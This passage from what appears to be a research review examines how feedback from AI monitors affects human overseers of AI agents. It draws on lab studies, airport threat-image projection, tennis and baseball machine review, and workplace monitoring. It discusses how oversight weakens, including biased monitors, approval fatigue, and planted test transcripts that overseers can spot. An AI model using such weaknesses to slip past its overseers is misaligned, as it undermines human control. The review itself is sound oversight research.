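- A noisy algorithm made errors as large as the biased one's, but in random directions, and produced no significant change in people's bias or accuracy.

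The contrast between the last two suggests that a monitor's error rate matters less than whether its errors form a pattern. An overseer can learn a false rule from a monitor that always objects to deleting temporary files, while they can't learn much from random mistakes. People worked with each algorithm for only 30 trials, but in a follow-up with longer exposure to the biased algorithm, participants' bias grew over time.

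Participants also believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although Glickman and Sharot measured the same influence from both. A company therefore can't rely on overseers to report when a monitor is misleading them. However, participants saw the faces or dots only briefly and could not go back to check, whereas an overseer can reread a transcript.

Rereading helps only if the overseer judges the transcript afresh. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 hard two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and its actual accuracy was 75%. They then had plenty of time to check the answer, and spent about 20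 minutes researching the question online.

After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong explanation usually contains several true statements, and participants may have grown more confident each time they verified one. The effect also appeared in a later group, who earned $15 for every correct answer.

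Participants averaged 74% correct, or 73% if GPT-4 had also suggested what to look up. Ten other people who researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people who had seen the answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to be sure, but it looks as though seeing GPT-4's answers moved both strong and weak researchers' scores closer to GPT-4's own. In oversight, that would be a loss even if the average stayed the same, because the strongest overseers are the most likely to notice a monitor's mistakes.

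An overseer who reopens a transcript after a "You missed one" message is in much the same position as these freelancers. The overseer knows the verdict before rereading, and anyone who searches a long transcript for something suspicious will probably find it. In the numerical example, nearly nine in ten of the things found this way would be innocent.

Reading arguments for both answers might help people when the AI is wrong. In another study by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people discussed four questions each with an older model, GPT-3.5, and half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. This group did better on the questions that the model got wrong, although not significantly better overall. Jain and colleagues similarly showed raters two AI-written cases, one for each verdict. The raters no longer over-relied on the AI, but they did no better than unassisted raters on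 the sentences it got right, so they may have ignored it.

Jain and colleagues also found that raters who saw the AI's verdict, reasoning and evidence were correct 86% of the time on sentences the AI got right, up from 71.3% without help. On sentences the AI got wrong, these raters did significantly worse than without help, despite several warnings that it could be mistaken. Raters who saw only the search results and quoted evidence gained about half as much when the AI was right, reaching 79.3%, but they did no worse than without help when it was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% unassisted).

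The raters received this assistance before they decided, so it was advice rather than feedback. Nobody has tested whether feedback that contains only evidence would teach people more than feedback that includes a verdict. However, the more leading kinds of help harmed practised raters, whose unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had by then risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and this fits the arithmetic about skilled overseers.

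### Planted test cases

Planted test cases avoid mistaken feedback because whoever plants them knows the answers. Suppose a company adds 30 bad transcripts to the overseer's 1,000, and the overseer misses 40% of them, the same share as with real ones. The overseer will receive 12 "You missed one" messages, all true, whereas the monitor would have sent 54, only seven of them true.

Airports have long used this method to test *screeners*, the security officers who inspect X-ray images of baggage. In *threat image projection*, the X-ray system adds a prerecorded image of a prohibited item, such as a gun, knife or bomb, to the image of a passenger's bag. Airports typically do this to between 1% and 4% of bags, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025). A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately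 shows whether it had planted an image. If it had, the screener inspects the X-ray image again without the planted item. If it had not, staff examine the bag itself. A screener who does not respond to a planted image in time sees a message that they missed it, according to *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005).

The planted images let screeners practise on threats they would otherwise almost never see, and also give each screener a score. European Union rules require extra training for screeners whose score is too low, and some airports reward or penalise screeners based on it, so it matters how much of the score is luck.

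Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They measured *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first impression, but they recommend at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the person. Screeners needed to see, on average, 125 planted images for a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9.

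A standard formula predicted these changes well. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If a test with 125 images has a reliability of 0.7, one with 20 images has a reliability of only about 0.27. If overseers differ from each other about as much as these screeners do, luck would account for nearly three-quarters of the variation in their scores on 20 planted transcripts. Such a test could still teach them about the cases they missed, but it would be a very poor basis for deciding who should lose their job.

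Because a reliable score can still measure the wrong thing, Buser and colleagues compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of these items. A screener whose score on planted images was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the item, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. The scores therefore measured something useful, though a screener with a high score could still miss plenty of real threats.

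It is harder to say whether threat image projection makes screeners better. They detected more planted images over the years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had just got used to the images. The airport also had no comparison group without planted images. The best evidence of a benefit comes from laboratory experiments such as those by Becker and colleagues, in which planted targets helped people find real ones of the same kind.

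Companies that pay people to label data for AI systems use a similar method. They mix *gold questions*, which have known answers, into the work to judge how far they can trust each worker. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) describes a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. Someone who labels 1,000 items would answer about 32 gold questions. That may be enough to decide how much weight to give a worker's labels, but the airport figures suggest that it is too few to rank people fairly.

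Gold questions can also serve as an incentive. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) cites research in which rewards based on gold questions made workers more accurate. It also describes a payment scheme that encourages workers to skip questions they don't feel confident about. An overseer could skip a doubtful transcript by passing it to a colleague. Unlike a bonus for catching bad transcripts, a scheme like this would reward good calibration.

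### How planted tests can mislead

Planted threats are useful as tests only if they resemble real threats. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images from their own airport. The screeners considered 34% of them unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others showed a threat where no terrorist would put it, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the images with a threat added to loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a threat added to a bag.

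Unrealistic tests are usually easier, so they make people look better than they are. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners found planted images more often than they found real items in covert tests. More seriously, screeners may learn to search for signs of a planted image instead of signs of a threat. Riz à Porta and colleagues think planting images still works because most of the images looked realistic.

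Planted transcripts could have similar flaws. If someone inserts a forbidden command into an otherwise ordinary transcript, the agent's later steps may show no sign that the command ran. An overseer who noticed this would catch every such test without getting better at recognising real misbehaviour.

People can also recognise repeated tests. The airport in the study by Buser and colleagues had two libraries of about 1,000 images each, and each prohibited item appeared in four images taken from different angles. The average screener saw 345 planted images every six months, so in three years they would see as many as both libraries contained. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, but many would still repeat. Data labellers can also recognise gold questions when a company has only a few, and they can share the answers with each other. Some companies could avoid this by automatically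 generating new gold questions from data that people have already labelled, although someone still has to check the software's changes.

Planted cases also make problems seem more common. Adding 30 bad transcripts to 1,000 that already contain 20 raises the share of bad ones from 2% to almost 5%. This can help, since people miss fewer targets when they expect more of them. But most of the bad transcripts an overseer finds will then be tests. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no planted image.

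The same assumption would be dangerous in oversight. In the example with 30 planted transcripts, the overseer flags 18 planted ones, 12 really bad ones and 49 good ones. Suppose the software then marks which of these were tests. Of the 61 that were not, 12 are really bad, or about one in five. The message "This was not a test" is true for all 61, but an overseer who took it to mean "This transcript is harmless" would dismiss every real problem they had found.

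Threat image projection usually plants only threats, which is another limitation. It measures hits but not false alarms, so nobody can calculate screeners' d′ or criterion from the results. Some airports' checked-baggage systems instead insert complete prerecorded images of bags, including harmless ones. A company could easily do the same with transcripts, which are already recordings. It would be difficult to make sure that the supposedly harmless transcripts really are harmless, and a mistake would bring back the false feedback that planted cases are meant to prevent.

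A company could test the monitor as well as the overseer by giving both the same planted transcripts. It could then estimate how often the monitor's "You missed one" messages are right and whether the monitor tends to miss what overseers miss. The test would reveal blind spots only for the kinds of misbehaviour that somebody had thought to plant.

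## Records of sports officials reviewed by machines

Planted test cases give a company the correct answers to only a few of an overseer's decisions. In professional tennis and baseball, cameras show whether certain officials were right on almost every call. Researchers can therefore count these officials' mistakes before and after machine review began, including mistakes nobody noticed at the time.

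The officials are experienced and doing their usual job, and the records cover whole seasons rather than a single laboratory session. But no sport introduced machine review at random, and it often came with other changes.

### Line calls in tennis

Tennis officials call whether a ball lands in or out. In 2006, professional tournaments began letting players challenge these calls using Hawk-Eye, a camera system with an average error of 3.6 millimetres, according to its maker. Each player had two or three challenges per set and lost one only if it failed. A large screen showed the ball's path to the whole stadium, and if the official had been wrong, the call changed immediately.

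Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, studied 698 men's singles matches from 2005 to 2008. In 109 of them, Hawk-Eye recorded where balls landed but players could not yet challenge calls. The records did not include the officials' calls, so the researchers inferred them from what happened next. For example, if a player hit the ball out and still won the point, an official must have called it in. Where a challenge had changed a call, the researchers used the original call.

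Once players could challenge calls, officials called more close balls "in". For balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points from about 25%. For balls that landed up to 20 mm inside it, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. These estimates adjust for ball speed, score and type of tournament.

An "out" call stops play, so it resembles an overseer's flag. Officials' criterion had become stricter, meaning they needed more evidence before stopping play, while their overall accuracy changed less. Within 100 mm of the line, the share of wrong calls fell by 1.1 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. This doesn't prove that officials got better at telling in from out, but they also don't seem to have stopped trying because a machine would catch their mistakes, or because they resented control, as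 some participants in Falk and Kosfeld's game did.

The effect may differ by kind of shot. Officials' overall accuracy did not change on serves, which travel at about 150 km/h. On other shots, which average 83 km/h, mistakes fell by an estimated 2.3 points, a marginally significant result. Almog and colleagues suggest that officials may have taken more care, and that care helps more when the ball is slower. If so, overseers who read transcripts at their own pace could benefit even more from taking care.

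The study's main weakness is that its matches without challenges came from only seven tournaments, which nearly all took place before the others and included a larger share of top-tier events. The estimated rise in mistaken "in" calls exceeded the average change just inside the line by 14.5 points. When the researchers compared only tournaments that appeared in both periods, this gap shrank to 10.2 points and was no longer significant. However, a leading official told the researchers that umpires' training and assessment had stayed the same and that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in. Umpires probably did change their criterion, but the size of the change is uncertain.

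### The cost of an overturned call

Almog and colleagues think officials shifted towards "in" because reversing an "out" call causes them more trouble than reversing an "in" call. If an official wrongly calls a ball in during a rally, Hawk-Eye shows that it was out, and that settles who won the point. If the official wrongly calls a ball out, play stops, and the umpire in charge must then decide whether the opponent could have returned the ball, and either award the point or order a replay. A player may well dispute that decision too.

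A general dislike of being overturned would not explain the direction of the shift. Players overturned about 34% of mistaken "in" calls near the line but only 22% of mistaken "out" calls, so officials who only wanted to avoid reversals would have had reason to call more balls out.

Learning could explain this shift, however. Without challenges, officials made 8.28 mistaken "out" calls and 5.61 mistaken "in" calls per 100 balls near the line. With challenges, the rates were almost equal, at 6.27 and 6.19. Officials who learned from Hawk-Eye that they called too many balls out would have changed their calls in the same direction. The shift also grew from month to month, as it might if officials were learning. But on serves within 20 mm of the line, their error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points, which is harder to explain as learning.

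Whatever caused it, the shift affected how much the sport gained from review. The table shows mistakes per 100 balls within 100 mm of the line. The middle column applies the observed correction rates to officials' earlier mistakes, as if their own calls had stayed the same. The last row assumes that a mistaken "in" call does ten times as much harm as a mistaken "out" call, and that correcting a mistake does no harm.

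| Mistakes left uncorrected | No challenges | Challenges, officials unchanged | Challenges, as observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken "in" calls | 5.61 | 3.71 | 4.10 |
| Mistaken "out" calls | 8.28 | 6.49 | 4.92 |
| All mistakes | 13.89 | 10.20 | 9.02 |
| Total harm, if "in" mistakes are ten times worse | 64.4 | 43.6 | 45.9 |

Officials' new behaviour reduced the number of mistakes, but it would have increased the total harm if a mistaken "in" call were more than about four times as bad as a mistaken "out" call. Tennis has no obvious reason to weigh the two mistakes so differently, but many organisations that oversee AI have one. Passing a dangerous transcript corresponds to a mistaken "in" call, and it can easily be more than four times as bad as a needless investigation.

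The direction of such a shift would depend on which mistakes had worse consequences for overseers, as with bonuses and threats of dismissal. Embarrassment could be enough to cause it, for instance if a monitor overruled an overseer's flag in front of the engineers whose work the flag had halted.

After a call was reversed, officials also seemed to tend to avoid the same kind of mistake later in the match. After Hawk-Eye overturned an "out" call, the probability that they would call a close ball "in" rose by 11.5 percentage points more than after it upheld one. The opposite shift, after an overturned "in" call, was 6.7 points and not quite statistically significant.

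Some of this may be an artefact of the small number of close calls. The average match with challenges had fewer than five balls within 20 mm of the line. The calls before a reversal include the overturned "out" call itself, so they always contain at least one mistaken "out", while the calls afterwards may contain none. Even an official who ignored the reversal would therefore appear to shift towards "in". The comparison with upheld calls reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because an upheld "out" call was not a mistake.

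### Baseball umpires and their reports

In baseball, an umpire behind the batter judges every pitch that the batter lets go by. The pitch is a "strike" if it passes through the *strike zone*, an imaginary box over home plate, and a "ball" if it doesn't. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let the batter advance. An umpire makes about 150 of these calls in a game.

Major League Baseball (MLB) has given umpires machine-made feedback for more than two decades. According to *Umpire Analytics* (Mills, 2017), the league installed a camera system in a few stadiums in 2001 and later sent umpires discs showing where each pitch went and what they had called. Some umpires never received theirs. Another umpire, Jerry Crawford, said in an interview that he threw his straight in the trash. In 2009 the league switched to a newer system, which gave umpires a detailed online report after each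 game.

Umpires then improved steadily, calling 85.35% of pitches correctly in 2008, 89.0% in 2014 and about 89.9% in 2015. Post, Li and Zimmerman found that the improvement continued through 2023 (*On the Association of Umpire Performance with Age and Experience in MLB*, 2026).

The gain in accuracy up to 2015 came mostly from pitches inside the zone. Umpires' accuracy rose from about 78.7% to 87.8% on true strikes, and from 88.4% to 90.7% on true balls. If a strike call is treated as a flag, sensitivity (d′) rose from 1.99 to 2.49 and the criterion (c) fell from 0.20 to 0.08. Mills reports that much of the gain came from low pitches that umpires had rarely called strikes, although the rulebook said they should. An umpire who starts applying the lower edge correctly will get more calls right, and so have a higher d′, without seeing the ball any better.

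In *The psychophysics of home plate umpire calls*, Flannagan, Mills and Goldstone (2024) used three million calls by 121 umpires from 2008 to 2015 to estimate separately where each umpire's boundary between balls and strikes lay and how abruptly calls changed across it. An umpire who sees pitches clearly has a sharper boundary than one who is often unsure. Umpires' boundaries moved closer to the rulebook and also became sharper. The sharpening is good evidence that they had become better at telling pitches apart.

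However, umpires continued to favour the home team by calling a slightly larger strike zone when its pitcher was throwing, and this bias hardly changed in eight years. Flannagan and colleagues conclude that reducing a bias requires measures aimed at that bias. An overseer might likewise catch more bad transcripts each month while continuing to judge one familiar agent too leniently. Cognitive feedback that compared the overseer's decisions across agents could reveal this habit, which a list of individual mistakes might never do.

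It is difficult to say how much of the improvement came from feedback. Mills (2017), in *Technological innovations in monitoring and evaluation*, found that the timing of the improvement fits the arrival of new monitoring and, later, of better training and feedback. But the league introduced each change for all its umpires at roughly the same time, so there was no comparison group of umpires who didn't receive the reports. The league was also telling umpires more firmly which zone to call.

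The early camera system allowed a better comparison because only some stadiums had it. Bradbury (2019), in *Monitoring and Employee Shirking*, found that monitoring had some effect, but that umpires responded strongly to the league's instructions even where no machine monitored them. Clear instructions may therefore explain much of the improvement attributed to feedback. A company that introduced an AI monitor and issued new guidance to overseers in the same month could likewise credit the monitor for the effect of the guidance.

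Younger umpires improved faster than older ones. Experienced people may make less use of feedback, as the survey of reviewers at ICLR suggested, but younger umpires probably also have better eyesight, and many are competing for permanent contracts. Changes in the tracking equipment also make the later records harder to interpret, although Post and colleagues found no unusual jump in accuracy in 2017, when the league changed systems.

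### Challenges in baseball

In 2026, MLB added challenges much like those in tennis. The umpire still makes every call, but the batter, pitcher or catcher can immediately ask an automated system to check it. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) analysed 8,447 challenges from the season up to late August, of which 53.6% succeeded. It compared umpires' calls in 2026 with a forecast based on the trend from 2015 to 2025.

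Umpires called a smaller strike zone than the trend predicted, but its boundary was about as sharp as expected. For the most common type of fastball, they wrongly called strikes on 25.0% of pitches just outside the zone, down from an average of 41.9% in earlier years. They wrongly called balls on 15.4% of pitches just inside the zone, almost the same as before.

This looks like another change of criterion, but challenges may not have caused it. The league redefined the strike zone in the same season, basing its top and bottom on the batter's height. Lee and colleagues measured every season against the new zone, so some earlier calls counted as mistakes may have been correct when umpires made them. They adjusted for the old definitions but could not observe umpires working under the new definition without challenges.

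They also found that when a lost challenge showed an umpire's zone was too small at one edge, the umpire called a larger zone at that edge for the rest of the game. The other three edges did not move noticeably, and the boundary did not become sharper. The shift had disappeared by the umpire's next game, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a small lasting effect. After a call that made the zone too large, the change was toward a smaller zone but was not statistically significant.

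Lee and colleagues found an apparent shift in umpires' calls after a reversal, but only within the same game. If the correction fades by the next game, overruling overseers may not teach them anything lasting. But umpires may also have barely reacted at all. The overturned pitch counts among the calls before the reversal, so the artefact in the tennis comparison could arise here too, and it would produce the same pattern.

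Challenges are also limited as feedback because umpires learn only about the calls that players contest. When a call was wrong by one to three inches, the batting side challenged it roughly 19% to 30% of the time, and the fielding side 31% to 65%. An umpire who judged their accuracy by challenges alone would conclude that they were wrong more than half the time. A monitor that reported only disputed transcripts would give overseers a similarly distorted picture.

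The prospect of a challenge may also influence umpires. According to Almog and colleagues, *Avoiding Being Caught* (Michopoulos et al., 2026) shows that uneven pressure from challenges can shift umpires' thresholds within a game. Such pressure could change calls without teaching umpires anything about where pitches land.

Umpires might also lose skill if they rely on machines, a possibility Cho examined in *The Effect of Robot Assistance on Skills* (2024). Challenge records in tennis and baseball show no general decline in accuracy, but under both systems officials still make every call themselves. An overseer who sees an AI verdict before deciding gets less practice at judging unaided.

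Umpires may also have received real-time feedback on their calls in 2026. Fox News reports that ESPN journalist Jeff Passan said on a talk show that the league now allows it. Fox News credits this feedback for umpires becoming more accurate than ever. A talk-show remark is weak support for either claim, and it includes no comparison between umpires who used the feedback and umpires who did not. Comparisons with past accuracy are also unreliable because Umpire Scorecards, a website that grades umpires, changed its method for 2026 in a way that it expected to add about 1.5 mistakes per 100 pitches.

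If umpires can ask about their zone during a game, the study by Lee and colleagues would also be harder to interpret, because an umpire who adjusted after a lost challenge may have been responding to extra information rather than to the public reversal.

### Information, embarrassment and correction

Review can affect officials by showing them their mistakes, by showing those mistakes to other people and by changing the result. The table compares how the three main systems combined these effects.

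| System | Information for officials | Who sees the mistakes | Calls reversed | Change in officials' own calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball reports, from 2009 | Every call, after the game | The league, and fans who study the data | No | Boundary closer to the rulebook, and sharper |
| Tennis challenges, from 2006 | Challenged calls, at once | Everyone watching | Yes | More close balls called in |
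| Baseball challenges, 2026 | Challenged calls, at once | Everyone watching | Yes | Smaller strike zone, no sharper than expected |

The effect of the machine's corrections is the easiest to separate from the others. In tennis, uncorrected mistakes near the line fell from 13.89 to 9.02 per 100 balls with machine review. About three-quarters of that fall would have happened even if officials had kept making exactly the same calls. An organisation that judged its overseers by final results after review would credit them with the machine's corrections.

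The effects of information and embarrassment are much harder to tell apart. Television replays exposed some tennis officials' mistakes even before players could challenge calls, so publicity was not entirely new. But challenges made the exposure immediate and added the reversal and any argument that followed. To find out which mattered, a league could randomly assign some officials to learn privately about the same calls that others saw reversed in public. None of these studies made this comparison.

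Sensitivity clearly improved only when umpires received reports on every call and no calls were reversed. This fits the laboratory evidence that people need to study examples to become better at telling cases apart. But it is weak evidence that reports are better than public reversals, because umpires had years to learn from the reports, while the study of baseball challenges covers less than one season.

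### Judgments without an agreed answer

Sports officials differ from overseers in that they judge where a ball went, which a camera can measure. Even so, tennis did not use Hawk-Eye challenges on clay courts during these years. A ball leaves a visible mark on clay that officials can check for themselves, and one experienced official explained that Hawk-Eye "might not agree with the mark the umpire is pointing at".

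Overseers can nearly always find evidence to contest a monitor's judgment. They can point to a line in a transcript and argue that the agent had permission to delete a file, and they may be right. Almog and colleagues caution that their results are most likely to apply where the reviewing system is highly accurate, because people can reasonably contest a less reliable one. Overseers whose objections to a fallible monitor are rejected may learn only to stop objecting.

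People can also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Baseball settled this by defining the strike zone, and when the league changed the definition in 2026, some pitches that had been strikes became balls. A company can likewise define exactly which actions violate a restriction, but a new kind of agent behaviour may not fit the definition. If the company changes its rules, overseers' measured accuracy will probably change even if their judgment doesn't.

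Hawk-Eye records where the ball landed whatever the official calls. Almog and colleagues contrast tennis with courts, where a judge who jails a defendant before trial prevents anyone from observing whether that person would have returned to court if released. An overseer who stops an agent halfway through a suspicious task is in the judge's position, because the company may never learn whether the agent would have done harm.

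## Field studies and surveys of overseers and monitored workers

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), the closest field study of AI oversight, followed eight tutors through a three-month statistics course at a German university. Unlike line officials, who learn within seconds whether a challenged call was right, the tutors worked for about two months without learning whether their reviews had any effect.

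### Eight tutors and an AI learning assistant

Each week, 159 students worked through exercises in a chat with the course's AI learning assistant. Besides teaching classes and marking exercises, each tutor read anonymised records of at least five conversations a week, looked for undesirable behaviour by the assistant and wrote comments on how it should have behaved. The comments did not change the assistant for the first two months, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality before letting them affect students.

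Faas and colleagues attended the tutors' weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave out four questionnaires. The tutors called the oversight work boring and tedious. In the first workshop, seven of the eight were unsure whether their comments made any difference. They were also unsure what they were supposed to aim for. One said that writing a comment felt "like giving an opinion", and later noticed that they had seen a problem in one chat and the opposite problem in another.

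In week 9, the researchers introduced six changes at once:

- a filter for choosing which conversations to review;
- a way to save conversations for later;
- a page for sharing conversations with the other tutors;
- a way to send messages to students;
- an inbox with comments on the tutors' own reviews;
- new instructions for the assistant, based on the tutors' comments, to keep explanations short and give less away in its hints.

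The inbox is the closest thing in the study to feedback from a monitor, but Faas and colleagues don't say whether a person or an AI system wrote the comments. One tutor valued the comments and wanted them more often and in real time.

The tutors' ratings of their *mastery* of the task rose for all but one of them, whose rating stayed the same. The three questions behind the rating asked whether the task gave tutors information about their performance, whether teammates gave them feedback, and whether they had clear goals. A tutor who had just received an inbox full of comments could truthfully give higher answers without having become better at reviewing. The tutors had also used the new interface for only about three weeks, and the study could not show which of the six changes raised the ratings. The researchers did not measure the accuracy of the reviews.

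The tutors' questionnaire answers also conflicted with their comments. In the second workshop, several praised the sharing page, and one said it created "a sense of community". But all but one rated the oversight task the same as before or worse for connecting with other people. Faas and colleagues suggest that the page made tutors more aware of how little contact the task still offered.

Measuring accuracy would have been difficult anyway, because nobody had decided what counted as a mistake by the assistant. Faas and colleagues argue that the teaching team or the system's provider has to decide this, and that no interface can. With an AI monitor, people could easily overlook that nobody had decided, because the monitor's comments would look like corrections but would be one more opinion about how much help a student should get.

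Some tutors enjoyed the task because it taught them things they could use in their own teaching. But Faas and colleagues warn that a tutor who learns from the assistant what a good explanation looks like may become less able to judge its explanations independently.

### What overseers ask for

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* reports on earlier workshops, led by Faas, in which 12 computer science students and psychology researchers with experience of marking designed the oversight interface they wanted. The participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Most began by marking every answer themselves, which they later agreed was inefficient.

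All four groups then considered adding a progress bar, though one later removed it. The groups also wanted a clear statement of their responsibilities and more information about how the AI system reached its marks. The researchers also proposed showing overseers the effect of their work, such as how many of the system's errors they had found or how many students had passed because of their oversight. They warned that too much feedback could backfire. Overseers who saw how many tests they had not checked, for example, might feel overwhelmed or conclude that they were supposed to check everything.

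Most of this feedback would show overseers how much they had done, not how well. A progress bar fills just as quickly when someone checks carelessly. A count of errors found is more informative, but it leaves out the errors the overseer missed and the correct marks they changed.

Showing overseers their effect on students could also bias them. One participant looked for answers that had received too many points, because this seemed most efficient, but felt bad about lowering students' marks. Another looked for students whom the system had failed unfairly and enjoyed the task more, reasoning that "too many points do not hurt the student". An overseer who follows these feelings will correct harsh marks and let generous ones pass. A message saying that three students had passed because of the overseer's work would probably strengthen that habit, although it would make the work feel more worthwhile.

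### Approval fatigue and loss of skill

The tutors could choose when to review conversations, and nothing waited for their approval. People who use AI agents, by contrast, often have to approve actions while the agent is working. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe how this can lead to *approval fatigue*, in which people who face one request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" in this position paper, which uses other people's research and reports no new experiment.

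The argument goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves human operators with the hardest situations while taking away the practice they need to handle them. Mitchell and colleagues cite several kinds of evidence that this applies to AI. In interviews, experienced software developers described shortcuts such as treating an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, or assuming that code was correct because it had passed its tests. Other developers have written that supervising coding agents is dull. Initial evidence from brain recordings also suggests that connectivity between brain regions is lower when people write essays with an AI system's help.

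This evidence makes approval fatigue plausible, but it is weaker on lasting loss of skill. The essay writers were using AI to do a task, not checking its work, and a difference in brain activity while they had help doesn't show that they write worse without it. The developers' shortcuts could come from a lack of time as easily as from a loss of ability. Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise as a long plan unfolds. That is a good reason to expect overseeing agents to be harder, but it doesn't show whether people get worse at it over time.

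They suggest that organisations watch for signs of fatigue, such as a reviewer spending less and less time on each decision while approving the same share, or disagreeing with the agent less often. "Guardian agents", a kind of AI monitor, could check for these signs and alert the reviewer. A monitor could give this feedback on how someone is reviewing without having the right answer to any case.

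The signs are ambiguous, because reviewers also get faster with experience and should disagree less often with an agent that has improved. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 transcripts are bad, and that an overseer catches 60% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones, for a total of 72 flags. If the agent improves and only 20 transcripts are bad, the same overseer will flag 61. They will also flag about 61 if the agent has not improved but fatigue has raised their criterion (c) from 0.70 to 0.80. A monitor that counted flags could not distinguish these situations, and might tell an alert overseer to take a break.

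Planted test cases, which Mitchell and colleagues also recommend, can tell them apart by showing whether the overseer is missing more. The suggested response to a missed test is a break, a change of task or retraining, none of which requires the company to treat the overseer as a poor performer.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking overseers in this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could later use the data to evaluate staff. They also mention Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. For example, an overseer who knows that the company tracks reading time can leave a transcript open without reading it.

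### Electronic monitoring at work

Employers have monitored staff electronically for decades, for example by recording calls or counting keystrokes. The largest body of evidence here comes from *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022), which pooled 233 effects from 70 groups of participants. The table gives average correlations with monitoring, with the number of groups behind each one in brackets.

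| Outcome | All studies | Monitoring without feedback | Monitoring with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 (16) | −0.10 (5) | −0.31 (2) |
| Stress | 0.11 (34) | −0.02 (11) | 0.27 (4) |
| Performance | −0.01 (32) | −0.02 (21) | 0.05 (6) |

Monitored people were slightly less satisfied and slightly more stressed, and performed no better. The confidence interval for performance runs from −0.06 to 0.03, so a substantial average benefit is unlikely. The result was the same whether researchers measured the quantity or quality of work.

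The last column rests on very few studies, so it is weak evidence against giving overseers feedback from a monitor. The settings also differed. Nearly all the studies of monitoring without feedback took place in laboratories, where the tasks included folding paper aeroplanes, while most of those that linked feedback to stress or dissatisfaction took place in real workplaces. Monitoring correlated with stress in workplaces generally (0.16) but not in laboratories (0.00). Some of the harm that appears to come from feedback may therefore come from having a real job at stake.

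Workplaces that give employees automated feedback may also differ in other ways, such as having more repetitive work or stricter targets. Siegel and colleagues suggest that the feedback itself may have been unhelpful, since seeing how much work they have done gives people little idea of how to do it better. They call their results on feedback tentative.

The correlation of 0.05 between performance and monitoring with feedback corresponds to an effect size (d) of about 0.1, a quarter of the average that Kluger and DeNisi found for feedback. The two figures measure different effects, because the monitoring studies compared monitored people with unmonitored ones, while Kluger and DeNisi compared feedback with no feedback. Any harm from the monitoring would therefore have reduced the measured benefit of the feedback.

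Monitoring also had a small positive correlation (0.09) with *counterproductive work behaviour*, such as doing less work than agreed. Siegel and colleagues interpret this as employees retaliating against an employer who seems to distrust them, much like the agents who gave less in Falk and Kosfeld's game. But employers may also monitor more closely where staff already misbehave.

Earlier research was more favourable. In a meta-analysis of feedback through electronic monitoring, Carroll (2006) concluded that more monitoring is associated with better performance. *The Invisible Eye?*, a report on two field studies, also found that employees handled calls better when less time passed between assessments. This seems to conflict with the hospital trials, in which repeated feedback was associated with smaller gains. However, the field studies did not randomly assign the intervals between assessments,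 and supervisors who assess staff often may also coach them more.

Monitoring increasingly comes as part of *algorithmic management*, in which software also assigns tasks and sets schedules. According to *The association between core functions of algorithmic management and work-related health problems*, earlier studies link algorithmic management to less autonomy, a faster pace of work and, in turn, poorer well-being, though the evidence is fragmented. Lu (2026), in *The algorithmic management paradox*, argues that researchers should ask which kind of autonomy such software affects and how this affects different kinds of performance. The tutors, for example, had plenty of freedom over when and how to review conversations, but they were bothered by having almost no influence over what happened as a result.

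Most of the monitored people in the studies that Siegel and colleagues pooled worked in call centres or took part in laboratory experiments, and half of the studies date from 2009 or earlier. Overseers do less standardised work, and they may find it odd to object to monitoring when they monitor an AI system themselves. Being monitored could still be just as stressful for them, particularly if they cannot tell how the monitor's verdicts are produced.

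### Surveillance by software and by people

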